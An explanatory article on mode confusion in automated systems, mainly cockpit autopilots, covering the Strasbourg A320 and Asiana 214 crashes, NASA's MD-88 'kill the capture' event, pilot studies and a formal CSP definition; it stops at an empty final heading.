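# Mode confusion in human use of automated systems, and why hazard analysis struggles to record it

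## What is mode confusion?

Mode confusion is a mismatch between what a person believes an automated system is doing or will do next and what it actually does. A mode is a state of the system that determines how it behaves and how it interprets the user's inputs, so the same turn of a knob can have different results in different modes. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem closely in airliner cockpits, mostly from around 1990. It also affects drivers who use driver assistance and people who hand tasks to AI agents. Mode confusion can cause an accident even when no part of the machine breaks, which makes it difficult for engineers who analyse hazards, since many of their methods start from parts that break.

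### The crash near Strasbourg

The standard example is the crash of an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter, which hit a mountain near Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes the flight almost second by second.

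The crew switched late from the approach they had planned to one that required a steady descent along a published slope. The captain calculated the slope as an angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot could fly this descent in two modes. In flight path angle mode, the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode, a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and small display window, and a button some distance away, in the middle of the panel, switched between them. The window showed 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "33", so the two settings differed only by a decimal point and by lettering a third the size of the digits.

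The aircraft started down at the correct point, almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and settled into a descent of about 3,300 feet per minute. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), a chapter of the same report, gives the proper rate as approximately 800 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed 58 seconds after the descent began, with the autopilot still engaged. Neither pilot had tried to stop the descent.

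Retellings tend to vary in their details. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, write that the display read "3.3" and that the intended descent was about 1,000 feet per minute. According to the commission's account, a display of "3.3" would have meant that the autopilot was in the right mode. The difference between 800 and 1,000 feet per minute is probably due to speed. A 3.3-degree slope works out at roughly 1,050 feet per minute at 180 knots, the speed the crew had selected before the descent, and at less once an aircraft slows for landing.

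Nobody knows for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. The captain may have dialled in 3.3 believing he had changed modes, when he had either forgotten to press the mode button or pressed the identical button for displaying altitude in metres, next to the knob. Or he may have meant to stay in vertical speed mode and, out of habit, set the digits he had just read out in his briefing. The commission called these explanations, taken together, "quite probable" and a fault in the control unit "very improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus A320-111*, reports that the commission found the mode mix-up "highly probable", which is slightly stronger than the commission's own wording.

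Strasbourg is therefore only a probable case of mode confusion, but the commission noted that crews made many errors of this type in A320 training, and that a few reported cases in service had become dangerous. After the accident, the window was changed to show the rate in full, as "-3300".

### The basic terms

Six terms recur in work on mode confusion. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the Strasbourg crash, assuming the captain believed he had changed modes.

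| Term | Meaning | At Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | A state of a system that determines how it behaves and how it interprets the user's inputs | Vertical speed; flight path angle |
| Mode error | An action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode | Dialling in 3.3 for the slope while vertical speed mode was active |
| Mode confusion | A mismatch between the user's belief about the system's mode, or about what that mode does, and the facts | The belief that the autopilot was holding an angle |
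| Mode awareness | The user's knowledge of the current mode, what it does and what will change it | Missing from the start of the descent to the impact |
| Mental model | A person's internal account of how a system behaves, used to predict it and to choose actions | "Set the angle and the aircraft follows the slope" |
| Automation surprise | An event in which automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something expected | Apparently none: neither pilot reacted to the rate of descent |

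A mode error is an action, while mode confusion is a state a person may be in for some time before doing anything wrong. The autopilot had almost certainly been in vertical speed mode for nearly two minutes before the descent, but the aircraft was flying level and the mode made no visible difference to its height. If the captain already thought the autopilot was in a different mode, he would have been confused for all of that time, but the confusion would have been harmless until he turned the knob.

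The definition of mode confusion also covers a user who knows which mode the system is in but misunderstands what that mode does. A driver may know that cruise control is on but wrongly believe that it will brake for a stopped lorry, because the driver's mental model of the system is faulty. According to the report *Applied Cognitive Science*, a mental model lets people predict how a system will behave if they take some action or if a component is not working properly. The Strasbourg pilots had had little time to build one. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for about 60, and the A320 was the first aircraft with an automatic flight path angle mode.

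### From text editors to autopilots

Mode errors were a topic in computing before they became one in aviation. In the early 1980s the psychologist Donald Norman was studying slips, which *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) defines as cases where the user's intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. Text editors supplied good examples. In vi, typing "l" moves the cursor to the right in command mode but inserts an "l" in insert mode, as the University of Alberta's *Human Error* lecture slides show. Norman's remedy was feedback, which O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarizes as making the state of the system clearly available to the user and ideally unambiguous.

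The A320 partly met that rule. Its autopilot mode appeared on the selection panel and on each pilot's main flight display, where a box surrounded any newly selected mode for ten seconds. But a pilot could read the mode only by looking within about two degrees of it, and the selected rate or angle did not appear on the main display. Both pilots were looking elsewhere, busy with the aircraft's sideways position, which had gone wrong during the turn towards the runway.

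In *The Humane Interface* (2000), the interface designer Jef Raskin made attention part of the definition. He called an interface modal for a given gesture if the current state is not the user's locus of attention and the interface can respond to the gesture in different ways depending on that state. Shift and Caps Lock both change what the letter keys do, but a user who is holding Shift down can hardly forget about it, whereas Caps Lock stays on after the finger has left the key. By Raskin's test, the A320's knob was modal for a crew absorbed in navigation, and arguably not for a crew reading the mode display while turning the knob. The same interface can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on how busy its user is.

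The modes in these accounts mostly stay as the user sets them. If someone leaves vi in insert mode, it will still be in insert mode when they return. Cockpit automation does not always stay in the mode the pilot selected. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, drew on a series of studies of airline pilots to widen the idea of mode error to include this behavior. They argued that a person supervising a flexible system with many modes has to know more about how it works, and also has to keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing in that mode.

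That second task is hardest when there are indirect mode transitions, which are changes of mode that the user did not directly command. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces these changes to how the system interprets earlier inputs, its internal logic and the conditions its sensors detect. The Strasbourg aircraft's autopilot could make such a change. With the flaps as they were, it would have left vertical speed mode automatically if the speed had reached 204 knots. According to the commission, the speed was 192 knots when the captain reacted to it, and the change never happened. The autopilot apparently stayed in the mode the crew had left it in, so Strasbourg is closer to Norman's text editor than to the cases that most interested Sarter and Woods.

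### Wrong for a long time, and not surprised

It would be natural to expect a user with a wrong model to find out quickly. Bredereke and Lankenau show with a toy example why this need not happen. Take a machine with four modes and a user whose mental model contains only three. If the user presses button *a* four times, the machine produces the outputs *x, y, z, x*, exactly as the user expects. If the user presses *a, b, a, a*, the machine produces *x, y, z, z*, and the user was expecting *x, y, z, x*. The machine and the model parted at the second press, when the machine entered the mode that the user does not know about. The user gets no hint of it until the fourth. And someone who never presses *b* can keep the wrong model for good, with every day of trouble-free use appearing to confirm it. (Bredereke and Lankenau go on to turn this picture into a formal definition.)

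Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. In real cockpits, this delay can use up the time available for recovery.

The Strasbourg crash may have involved mode confusion without any automation surprise, even though the aircraft behaved oddly. The vertical speed display turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twelve seconds later the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, which addressed the speed but not its cause. As far as the commission could tell, he never asked why an aircraft on a gentle approach should be speeding up.

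A pilot can also be surprised by the automation without being wrong about its mode, so counting surprises is a poor way to count mode confusions. About seven weeks earlier, the same captain was levelling off in another A320 when its descent steepened to 5,000 feet per minute, and he overrode the autopilot. This was clearly an automation surprise. The airline and the manufacturer investigated and could offer only two hypotheses, windshear or the captain's own use of the airbrakes, neither of which requires him to have been wrong about the mode.

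### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

Discussions of accidents often fail to distinguish mode confusion from other problems people have with automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence. For example, a pharmacist may understand the software's mode perfectly but dispense a dangerous dose because the software gave no warning, even though the patient's chart shows an allergy. Complacency is checking too little, as when a night operator stops looking at the gauges of a plant that has run smoothly for years. People can also lose skills through disuse. A pilot can know at once that the autopilot has disconnected and still fly badly by hand for lack of practice.

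Complacency is the hardest of these to distinguish from mode confusion because it helps prolong the confusion. The commission thought the Strasbourg captain failed to question the rising speed probably because he was almost totally confident that the autopilot would do what he had asked of it, "or what he thought it had been asked to do". Such confidence is complacency, while being wrong about what the autopilot had been asked to do is mode confusion. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since more hours of hand-flying will not help a pilot know which mode is active, and a clearer display does little for a pilot who has stopped looking at it.

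### Hazard analysis and its two kinds of "mode"

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. An airliner descending quickly towards high ground is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone dies depends on the terrain and how soon the crew reacts. Hazard analysis is the structured search for hazards and their causes, and the term also covers the documents that record the result. Engineers and safety specialists at the company building the system usually write these documents, with contributions from suppliers. Regulators rely on them to decide whether to approve a design, and operators may use them to develop procedures and training. Engineers who modify the system years later also need them to learn what the first team assumed. Many of these readers never meet the writers, so an assumption about the user that nobody wrote down is easily lost.

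The methods differ in where the search begins. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts and produces a table of how each can fail and with what effect. A fault tree begins with the unwanted event, such as flight into terrain, and traces it back through a branching diagram to the combinations of basic failures that could cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control and feedback, so the analyst can begin without a broken part. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that lead to a hazard in a given context. An example is setting 3.3 for the slope while the autopilot is in vertical speed mode. The analyst then writes loss scenarios, which explain why such an action could occur or why a safe one could fail to take effect. One possible explanation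 is a wrong process model. In STPA, a process model is a controller's internal model of the thing it controls, whether the controller is a human or a machine.

In FMEA, a failure mode is a way in which a component can fail, whereas the modes discussed so far are operating modes, states in which a working system behaves in a particular way. The Strasbourg investigation considered both kinds. Vertical speed was an operating mode, and on the probable explanation it worked as its designers intended. The improbable explanation involved a failure mode in which a faulty memory chip in the control unit could corrupt the value the pilot had selected. Investigators confirmed three such events, all in one aircraft, and the commission put the defect's frequency at one in a million flying hours. It had no comparable figure for pilots confusing the two operating modes, and noted that reports of such errors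 from airline service were sparse. The commission's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) therefore ask the authorities to re-evaluate the probability of undetected autopilot failures, but on the human side they ask for a study of how manufacturers could find out what users are likely to do.

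## Why did trained pilots lose track of their autopilots?

The autopilot at Strasbourg apparently did not change modes by itself, but much of the cockpit research of the 1990s concerned autopilots that did. One well-documented case happened in a simulator, where researchers could time events to a tenth of a second.

NASA had 22 airline crews fly realistic two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and of the MD-88, a more automated aircraft derived from it. In five episodes the aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. The NASA researcher Everett Palmer described one of these episodes, now known as "kill the capture", in a 1995 paper whose title begins with the captain's words, "Oops, it didn't arm". *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) and *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer,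 1999) both repeat Palmer's account with slight changes of wording.

### How the level-off disappeared

The MD-88's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. Vertical speed mode holds a set rate of climb, airspeed mode holds a set speed and lets the rate vary, and altitude hold keeps the aircraft level. The pilot can also arm a level-off at a chosen altitude. Without one, an aircraft in vertical speed or airspeed mode keeps climbing. A pilot could get by knowing only that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the armed level-off determines where it stops. Rushby proposes roughly this as a plausible mental model, and adds that the pilot would expect the level-off to stay armed until the aircraft reached the chosen altitude.

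Another pitch mode, altitude capture, bends the climb smoothly into level flight. The autopilot enters it automatically near the chosen altitude and disarms the level-off, because altitude capture now levels the aircraft. If the pilot then selects vertical speed or airspeed mode, altitude capture ends and nothing is left to stop the climb at that altitude.

| Event | Actual mode | What the captain probably believed | Mode display |
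|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared from 2,100 to 5,000 feet, the captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed, level-off armed | The same | Pitch window: vertical speed. Arm window: "ALT" |
| Passing 4,000 feet, he presses the airspeed button | Airspeed, level-off armed | The same | Pitch window: airspeed. Arm window: "ALT" |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot begins to level off | Altitude capture, level-off disarmed | Airspeed, level-off armed | Pitch window: altitude capture. Arm window: blank |
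| A tenth of a second later, he turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed, level-off disarmed | Vertical speed, level-off armed | Pitch window: vertical speed. Arm window: blank |
| The aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet | Vertical speed, level-off disarmed | The level-off had never armed | Pitch window: vertical speed. Arm window: blank |
| He presses the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levels at about 5,500 feet | Altitude hold | The same | Pitch window: altitude hold. A voice repeats "altitude" |

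The third column is a reconstruction from Rushby's model and what the captain said. The published account describes the display only around the switch to altitude capture, so the other pitch window entries are based on the assumption that the window showed the actual mode.

According to an outline entitled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the captain wanted a less abrupt level-off and took care to check the altimeter, the climb rate and the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The readings were correct when he looked. The autopilot changed mode as he reached, and nobody can notice a change on a display and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second.

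The pilot would have had about twelve seconds to catch the problem before the aircraft, climbing at 4,000 feet per minute, reached 5,000 feet. The arm window was blank throughout, but the pitch window presumably showed vertical speed, which he had just asked for. He would have had to notice that a three-letter word was missing from the arm window.

His remark was also wrong. The level-off had armed, about 3,000 feet lower down, and it disarmed when altitude capture began. He learned from the surprise that his aircraft was not going to level off, but not why. A pilot who drew the obvious lesson, to set an altitude and then check that the level-off has armed, could make the same mistake on the next flight.

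### Six features of a confusing design

In 1997 Nancy Leveson and colleagues, drawing on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots, listed six design features that can lead to mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode transitions, limits on operator authority, unintended side effects and poor feedback. Leveson and Palmer then analysed the MD-88 case by hand and, according to Rushby and colleagues, identified the indirect transition into altitude capture and the confusing interaction between the capture mode and the armed level-off.

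*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes a more elaborate indirect transition. The paper models a flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. The researchers based the model on a pilot's guide to the MD-11 and invented what they did not know about the real design. In one scenario, the aircraft is descending towards an altitude below which a speed limit applies. If it is still over the limit 750 feet above that altitude, the system levels it off, then resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit, all without a command from the pilot. The mode display does not change, and the only sign is a speed message that appears on a different screen and later vanishes. The feedback is also poor, arguably worse than on the MD-88, where the mode display did change.

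Inconsistent behaviour means that similar situations call for different actions, or that the same action has different results. In the same model, a message to add drag appears when the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, and the pilot must extend the speed brakes. A message to reduce drag appears when it is more than five knots too slow, but the pilot need not act, because the system will add thrust if the speed falls to ten knots below the target. On the MD-88, turning the vertical speed wheel changed only the rate of climb until altitude capture began, after which it also removed the limit on the climb.

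Losing the limit was an unintended side effect of an ordinary adjustment. Such side effects are older than the computerized cockpit. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were preoccupied with an apparent landing gear fault when a light force on the control wheel released the altitude hold. According to an accident table compiled by MITRE, a US research organisation, the crew did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed.

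Limits on operator authority are restrictions the system places on what the user can do. In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya after a pilot pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. The autopilot was in the mode for abandoning a landing, in which pushing on the control column did not disconnect it. The FAA (1996) human factors report lists these conflicting actions among the contributing causes. The MD-88 had the opposite problem, since nothing stopped the captain from leaving altitude capture a tenth of a second after the autopilot entered it. A lock would have prevented his overshoot, but it would hinder a pilot who had to change altitude suddenly during the capture.

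The remaining feature is an ambiguous interface, in which a control or display can mean more than one thing, like the shared knob at Strasbourg. On at least one autopilot, the mode display has read the same for a climb that would stop at the assigned altitude and for one that would take the aircraft away from it, so a pilot could study the display carefully and not know which was happening.

These features overlap a good deal, and a single turn of the MD-88's wheel involves at least four of them. The list is most useful for finding parts of a design that might confuse a pilot. Whether they will depends on what the pilot expects, and Rodriguez and colleagues leave that judgement to human factors experts.

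### Asiana flight 214

Eighteen years after Palmer's paper, a similar loss of protection contributed to a fatal accident. On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report in 2014.

The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to bring it down. But the autopilot's target altitude was set to 3,000 feet in case the landing had to be abandoned, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to maintain a set speed, but pulling the levers back with flight level change selected put it into a mode called "hold", in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not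 control speed.

The pilot believed that the autothrottle was still controlling the speed. The display showed "hold", but nobody in the cockpit appears to have noticed. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to little more than 100 before the impact. The board blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of speed and their late attempt to abandon the landing. It also found that the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, was a contributing factor.

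Both pilots were relying on a background limit, on height in the MD-88 and on speed in the 777, and removed it with an action meant to do something else. They could see the effect they intended, but the loss of the limit had no visible effect until it was needed.

The Strasbourg, MD-88 and Asiana cases all involved control of height and speed. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a master's thesis with the same title as the conference paper, Rodriguez (2000) names vertical flight control as one of the most common sources of mode confusion in pilots' reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

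### What pilots know and where they look

Woods and Sarter concluded that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction while the user's mental model has gaps and feedback is weak. Gaps in the mental model are the hardest of these conditions to observe from outside, and several studies have tried to find them.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation had done something unexpected, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. All the pilots received one takeoff event, and 89 pilots received each of four others. The researchers accepted an explanation if it gave an accurate cause, even when the pilot did not say how the cause produced the behaviour.

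| Event to explain | Pilots with only acceptable explanations | Pilots with none |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| Aircraft starts to capture an altitude, the pilot sets a lower one, and it climbs without levelling off | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| Aircraft ignores a turn selected just after takeoff | 48.3% | 32.0% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29.2% | 58.4% |
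| Aircraft misses the height restrictions on a programmed descent | 21.3% | 60.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but those figures seem to be numbers of pilots.)

The altitude event closely resembles "kill the capture," and about two pilots in five could not explain it. Mauro and colleagues suggest that the radio beam event was easier to explain because a pilot flying by hand can overshoot the beam for the same reasons as the autopilot. Hand-flying has no equivalent of altitude capture. The runway and descent events also depend on calculations that the pilot cannot see.

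The captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418, but neither rank, hours nor the source of their training made a detectable difference to how well they did. This fits with "kill the capture", which suggests that a pilot can meet a surprise and learn little from it. The test did not measure only what pilots knew about their own aircraft, because the instructions asked them to answer whether or not an event applied to the type they were flying. The written questions also left out the time pressure of a real cockpit, which would presumably make pilots do worse.

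*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reprints earlier studies of the same problem, including a survey of pilots and a simulator experiment. The survey found that many pilots did not understand the logic of the flight management system well enough to predict what it would do. In the experiment, 20 airline pilots worked through tasks chosen to probe their knowledge of the system. Most managed the routine tasks, but unusual situations with little time exposed gaps in their knowledge, and some pilots were unaware of these gaps. Such pilots have no reason to ask about the gaps in training, and a survey that relies on pilots' own assessments will miss them.

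Even a pilot who understands the autopilot well needs to know which mode it is in. In a study first reported in 2001, Randall Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and height, much more than the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft, so a more conspicuous display would not have been enough in those cases.

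By 1996 the FAA had found that mode confusion was not confined to any one aircraft type, manufacturer, operator or region. In 2013 *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a report by a working group of government and industry specialists, found that pilots were still selecting the wrong modes, and misunderstanding modes even when they had selected the right ones. The group had reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports from pilots. It looked for events that involved flight path management, so its totals are weak evidence of how often mode confusion happens on an ordinary flight.

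### Is "mode confusion" an explanation or a label?

Developers who heard about such findings often told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" or that the pilots' behaviour was "erratic". Human factors researchers use more respectable terms for the pilots' behaviour, but some of their colleagues doubt that these terms explain any more than "erratic" does.

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that constructs such as complacency replace one label with another and do not break the behaviour down into anything more basic. An investigator might say that pilots did not check the display because they were complacent, and then cite their failure to check it as the evidence of complacency. Such an explanation can never turn out to be false, and investigators can apply it to almost any accident in which somebody missed something.

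Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers measure these separately from performance and have tested predictions about them in many experiments. For example, an experimenter can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask a pilot where the other aircraft are. A pilot who has been flying well may still answer wrongly. Research on complacency has also produced testable predictions. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in the 1990s, people who supervised an automated task missed more of its failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied, provided they had other tasks to do at the same time.

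The reply is convincing for laboratory work, where the experimenter has a second measurement, but less so for accident reports, whose writers often have only the behaviour they are trying to explain.

Mode confusion is easier to establish than complacency because a flight recorder can show which mode the autopilot was in. The pilot's belief about the mode is harder to establish. In the MD-88 case, the captain's remark at 5,000 feet is evidence of what he had expected, separate from the error itself. But the Strasbourg commission had to infer which mode the captain thought he was in largely from the descent, which is what the belief is meant to explain.

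Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies much more strongly to "loss of mode awareness" when an investigator offers it as a cause without further explanation, since the phrase means only that the crew did not know the mode. Palmer's account avoids this problem by identifying the transition the captain missed, what he expected, and why the display did not correct his misunderstanding. Somebody could check each of those claims and find it wrong.

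*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), by Robert de Boer and Dekker, compared two explanations using a survey of 200 airline pilots about surprises they had experienced. One is that a surprise reflects a shortcoming in an individual's monitoring or knowledge, and the other is that it is a normal part of making sense of a changing situation, in which people act on an expectation until something doesn't fit it. The pilots' answers fitted the second explanation better. But pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remembered, so a survey like this will miss confusions that went unnoticed, and poor monitoring may matter most in those.

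### What has been tried in the cockpit

Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* identifies two main causes of surprises, poor mental models and poor information about the automation's state, which need different remedies. Proposals for the cockpit mostly involve fewer modes, better displays or more training.

Fewer modes would leave pilots with less to learn and track. Airlines have tried to limit the modes pilots use through company policy. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes policies that forbid some autopilot modes or require others, and notes that they may obstruct efforts to reduce landing accidents through wider use of automation. Such policies also cannot help with modes that the autopilot enters by itself. If an airline banned its pilots from selecting vertical speed mode near the assigned altitude, the autopilot would still enter altitude capture automatically.

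Limited evidence suggests that crews do not lose much with simpler equipment. When NASA compared crews in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, the differences in performance were generally small. Those that appeared favoured the older DC-9, whose crews also rated their workload lower. The two cockpits differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that having fewer modes caused the result. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can simplify the automation much, because it has to fly the aircraft through a complicated environment with little help from the pilot.

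There is more direct evidence for better displays, at least for noticing changes. In a simulator experiment published in 1999, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter signalled unexpected mode changes by touch, by sight or by both. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster when they received a touch signal, which did not interfere with their visual tasks. But a pilot who feels a buzz on the wrist learns only that something has changed. The eye-tracking study suggests that some pilots would then look at the new mode and still not understand its consequences.

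Other designs are meant to help pilots understand what the automation is doing. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when their system stops and restarts a descent, which would keep the indirect transition but make it visible. Hutchins designed an interface on which both pilots could see the state of the automation, act on it and discuss what it was doing. Mumaw later proposed an "interpreter display" that would describe the automation's current behaviour and targets in plain terms, so that pilots would not have to infer them from mode names. On the MD-88, such a display might have shown "climbing at 4,000 feet per minute, no level-off set", which would probably have been much harder to overlook than an empty window. All three designs are proposals, supported more by the diagnosis of mode confusion than by trials with pilots.

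The industry has generally put more faith in training. A US team studying loss-of-control accidents ranked better training on automated flight systems sixth among 536 possible interventions, and better feedback from the automation 22nd. But training has to fit into the time airlines will pay for. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint from training managers as "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Another is that pilots learn a few basic modes in training and pick up the rest on the line. When training methods improve, competition encourages airlines to shorten the training instead of raising its standard.

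Mauro and colleagues concluded from their questionnaire that current training does not reliably produce a deep understanding. They want pilots to learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches them or fails to. This would be better than memorizing procedures, but it might not have helped the MD-88 captain. He could have known all four things about altitude capture without knowing that touching the vertical speed wheel would end it, or that the level-off he had set was no longer armed.

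## Can mode confusion be defined exactly enough to check a design for it?

Palmer and the Strasbourg commission worked backwards from something that had already gone wrong. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began trying to find such problems in advance. They wrote two descriptions, one of how the machine behaves and one of how its user thinks it behaves, and had a computer search for a sequence of events on which the two disagree. The search requires an exact definition of disagreement. Bredereke and Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, reviewed the earlier work, concluded that nobody had defined mode confusion rigorously, and proposed a definition.

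### The two-machine example

Both descriptions are state machines. A state machine is a list of modes with rules for what output each input produces in each mode and which mode comes next. The two descriptions differ in Bredereke and Lankenau's toy machine, which has an extra mode (mode 4 here) that the user does not know about. In both the machine and the user's model, pressing *a* repeatedly leads from mode 1 to mode 2 to mode 3 and back to mode 1, with the outputs *x*, *y* and *z*.

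Pressing *b* in mode 2 gives the output *y* in both. In the user's model it then leads to mode 3, but the machine goes to mode 4. There *a* gives *z*, as it does in mode 3, but it does not take the machine back to mode 1. The sequence *a, b, a, a* runs as follows:

| Press | Machine's mode before the press | Mode the user believes it is in | Machine's output | Output the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
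| *a* | 1 | 1 | *x* | *x* |
| *b* | 2 | 2 | *y* | *y* |
| *a* | 4 | 3 | *z* | *z* |
| *a* | Not 1 | 1 | *z* | *x* |

Paying closer attention would not help the user before the fourth press, because the outputs until then are the same whether the machine is in mode 3 or mode 4. Displaying the mode number would reveal the mismatch two presses earlier, provided the user looked at it and knew what "4" meant.

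### The definition

Bredereke and Lankenau start from the principle that a machine must not surprise its user. A machine can surprise its user by doing something that the user's model of it rules out, or by not doing something that the model requires. For example, a caller who has dialled a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. It would be a surprise of the first kind if the caller's own phone started to ring, and a surprise of the second kind if the caller heard nothing.

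They express both conditions in CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact through events. A *trace* is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A *failure* is a trace together with a set of events that the process may refuse after it, and has nothing to do with a broken part. A process $P$ is a *failures refinement* of a process $S$ if every trace of $P$ is also a trace of $S$ and every failure of $P$ is also a failure of $S$:

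$$S \sqsubseteq_F P \iff \mathrm{traces}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{traces}(S) \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{failures}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{failures}(S)$$

Here $S$ is a specification and $P$ is its intended implementation. The condition on traces alone is too weak, because a dead phone would satisfy it by never doing anything unexpected. The dead phone violates the condition on failures, because it refuses both tones when the specification requires one of them.

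For mode confusion, the specification is what the user expects, and the implementation is the machine as the user perceives it. The toy machine breaks the first condition because it can perform the trace *a, x, b, y, a, z, a, z*, which the user's model does not contain.

The definition refers to the machine as perceived because the senses miss some events and delay others. For example, someone in a noisy room may not hear a warning tone. The user's beliefs about those senses go on the other side of the comparison, with the user's beliefs about the machine. A driver who knows about a blind spot expects to miss things in it, so a sudden swerve away from something unseen will not contradict the driver's beliefs.

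The last step is to remove from both descriptions whatever has no bearing on safety. A wheelchair about to turn its wheels to 30 degrees is in a different state from one about to turn them to 35 degrees. If the difference has no effect on how the wheelchair avoids obstacles, Bredereke and Lankenau treat the two states as one mode. Write REQ for the machine's required behaviour, SENSE for the user's senses, a raised M for the user's mental model of either, and SAFE for the restriction to safety. Mode confusion then occurs if and only if

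$$\mathrm{SENSE}^{M}_{SAFE}(\mathrm{REQ}^{M}_{SAFE}) \ \not\sqsubseteq_F \ \mathrm{SENSE}_{SAFE}(\mathrm{REQ}_{SAFE})$$

that is, if the machine as perceived is not a failures refinement of what the user expects, as far as safety goes.

Bredereke and Lankenau call any such mismatch an automation surprise, and mode confusion is the safety-relevant kind. Their usage is wider than the ordinary one, in which somebody has to be surprised. Strasbourg would count as an automation surprise in their sense if the captain thought he was setting an angle, even though the descent apparently surprised neither pilot. So would the mismatch between the toy machine and a user who never presses *b*. The wider usage helps in checking a design, since the aim is to find mismatches before anyone runs into them.

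However, the restriction to safety means that engineers must decide which behaviour is relevant before the comparison starts, and the definition assumes that they decide correctly. If they wrongly leave something out, it will be missing from both descriptions and no check will find it.

### Four causes

Each part of the definition can go wrong separately, which gives four causes of mode confusion. The user may have wrong knowledge of the machine, such as not knowing that mode 4 exists. The user may know the machine well but simplify it wrongly when concentrating on a task. For example, an MD-88 pilot might know that altitude capture disarms the level-off but overlook this during a busy climb. Wrong observation means that the user misses an event because it is out of sight or because they are attending to something else. Wrong processing means that the user has the right model and sees the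 right things but loses track, for instance by forgetting the current mode.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, had listed only the first three. Memory lapses fit the definition awkwardly, because a forgetful user's knowledge of the machine may be accurate. In the later paper, they suggest that users rebuild a working model from long-term knowledge whenever they need one, and that a lapse can make this model start in the wrong mode.

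Unlike Leveson's six design features, these causes describe what went wrong between the design and the person. An indirect mode transition can confuse both a pilot who never learned about it and one who knows about it but was looking elsewhere, and a better manual would help only the first. For changes that users cannot perceive, Bredereke and Lankenau recommend adding a signal, such as a light, that shows what the machine has done. For wrong knowledge, they recommend that engineers rigorously document the machine's requirements and mark the safety-relevant ones, so that writers of manuals and training courses have a complete source.

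### Searching a design for mismatches

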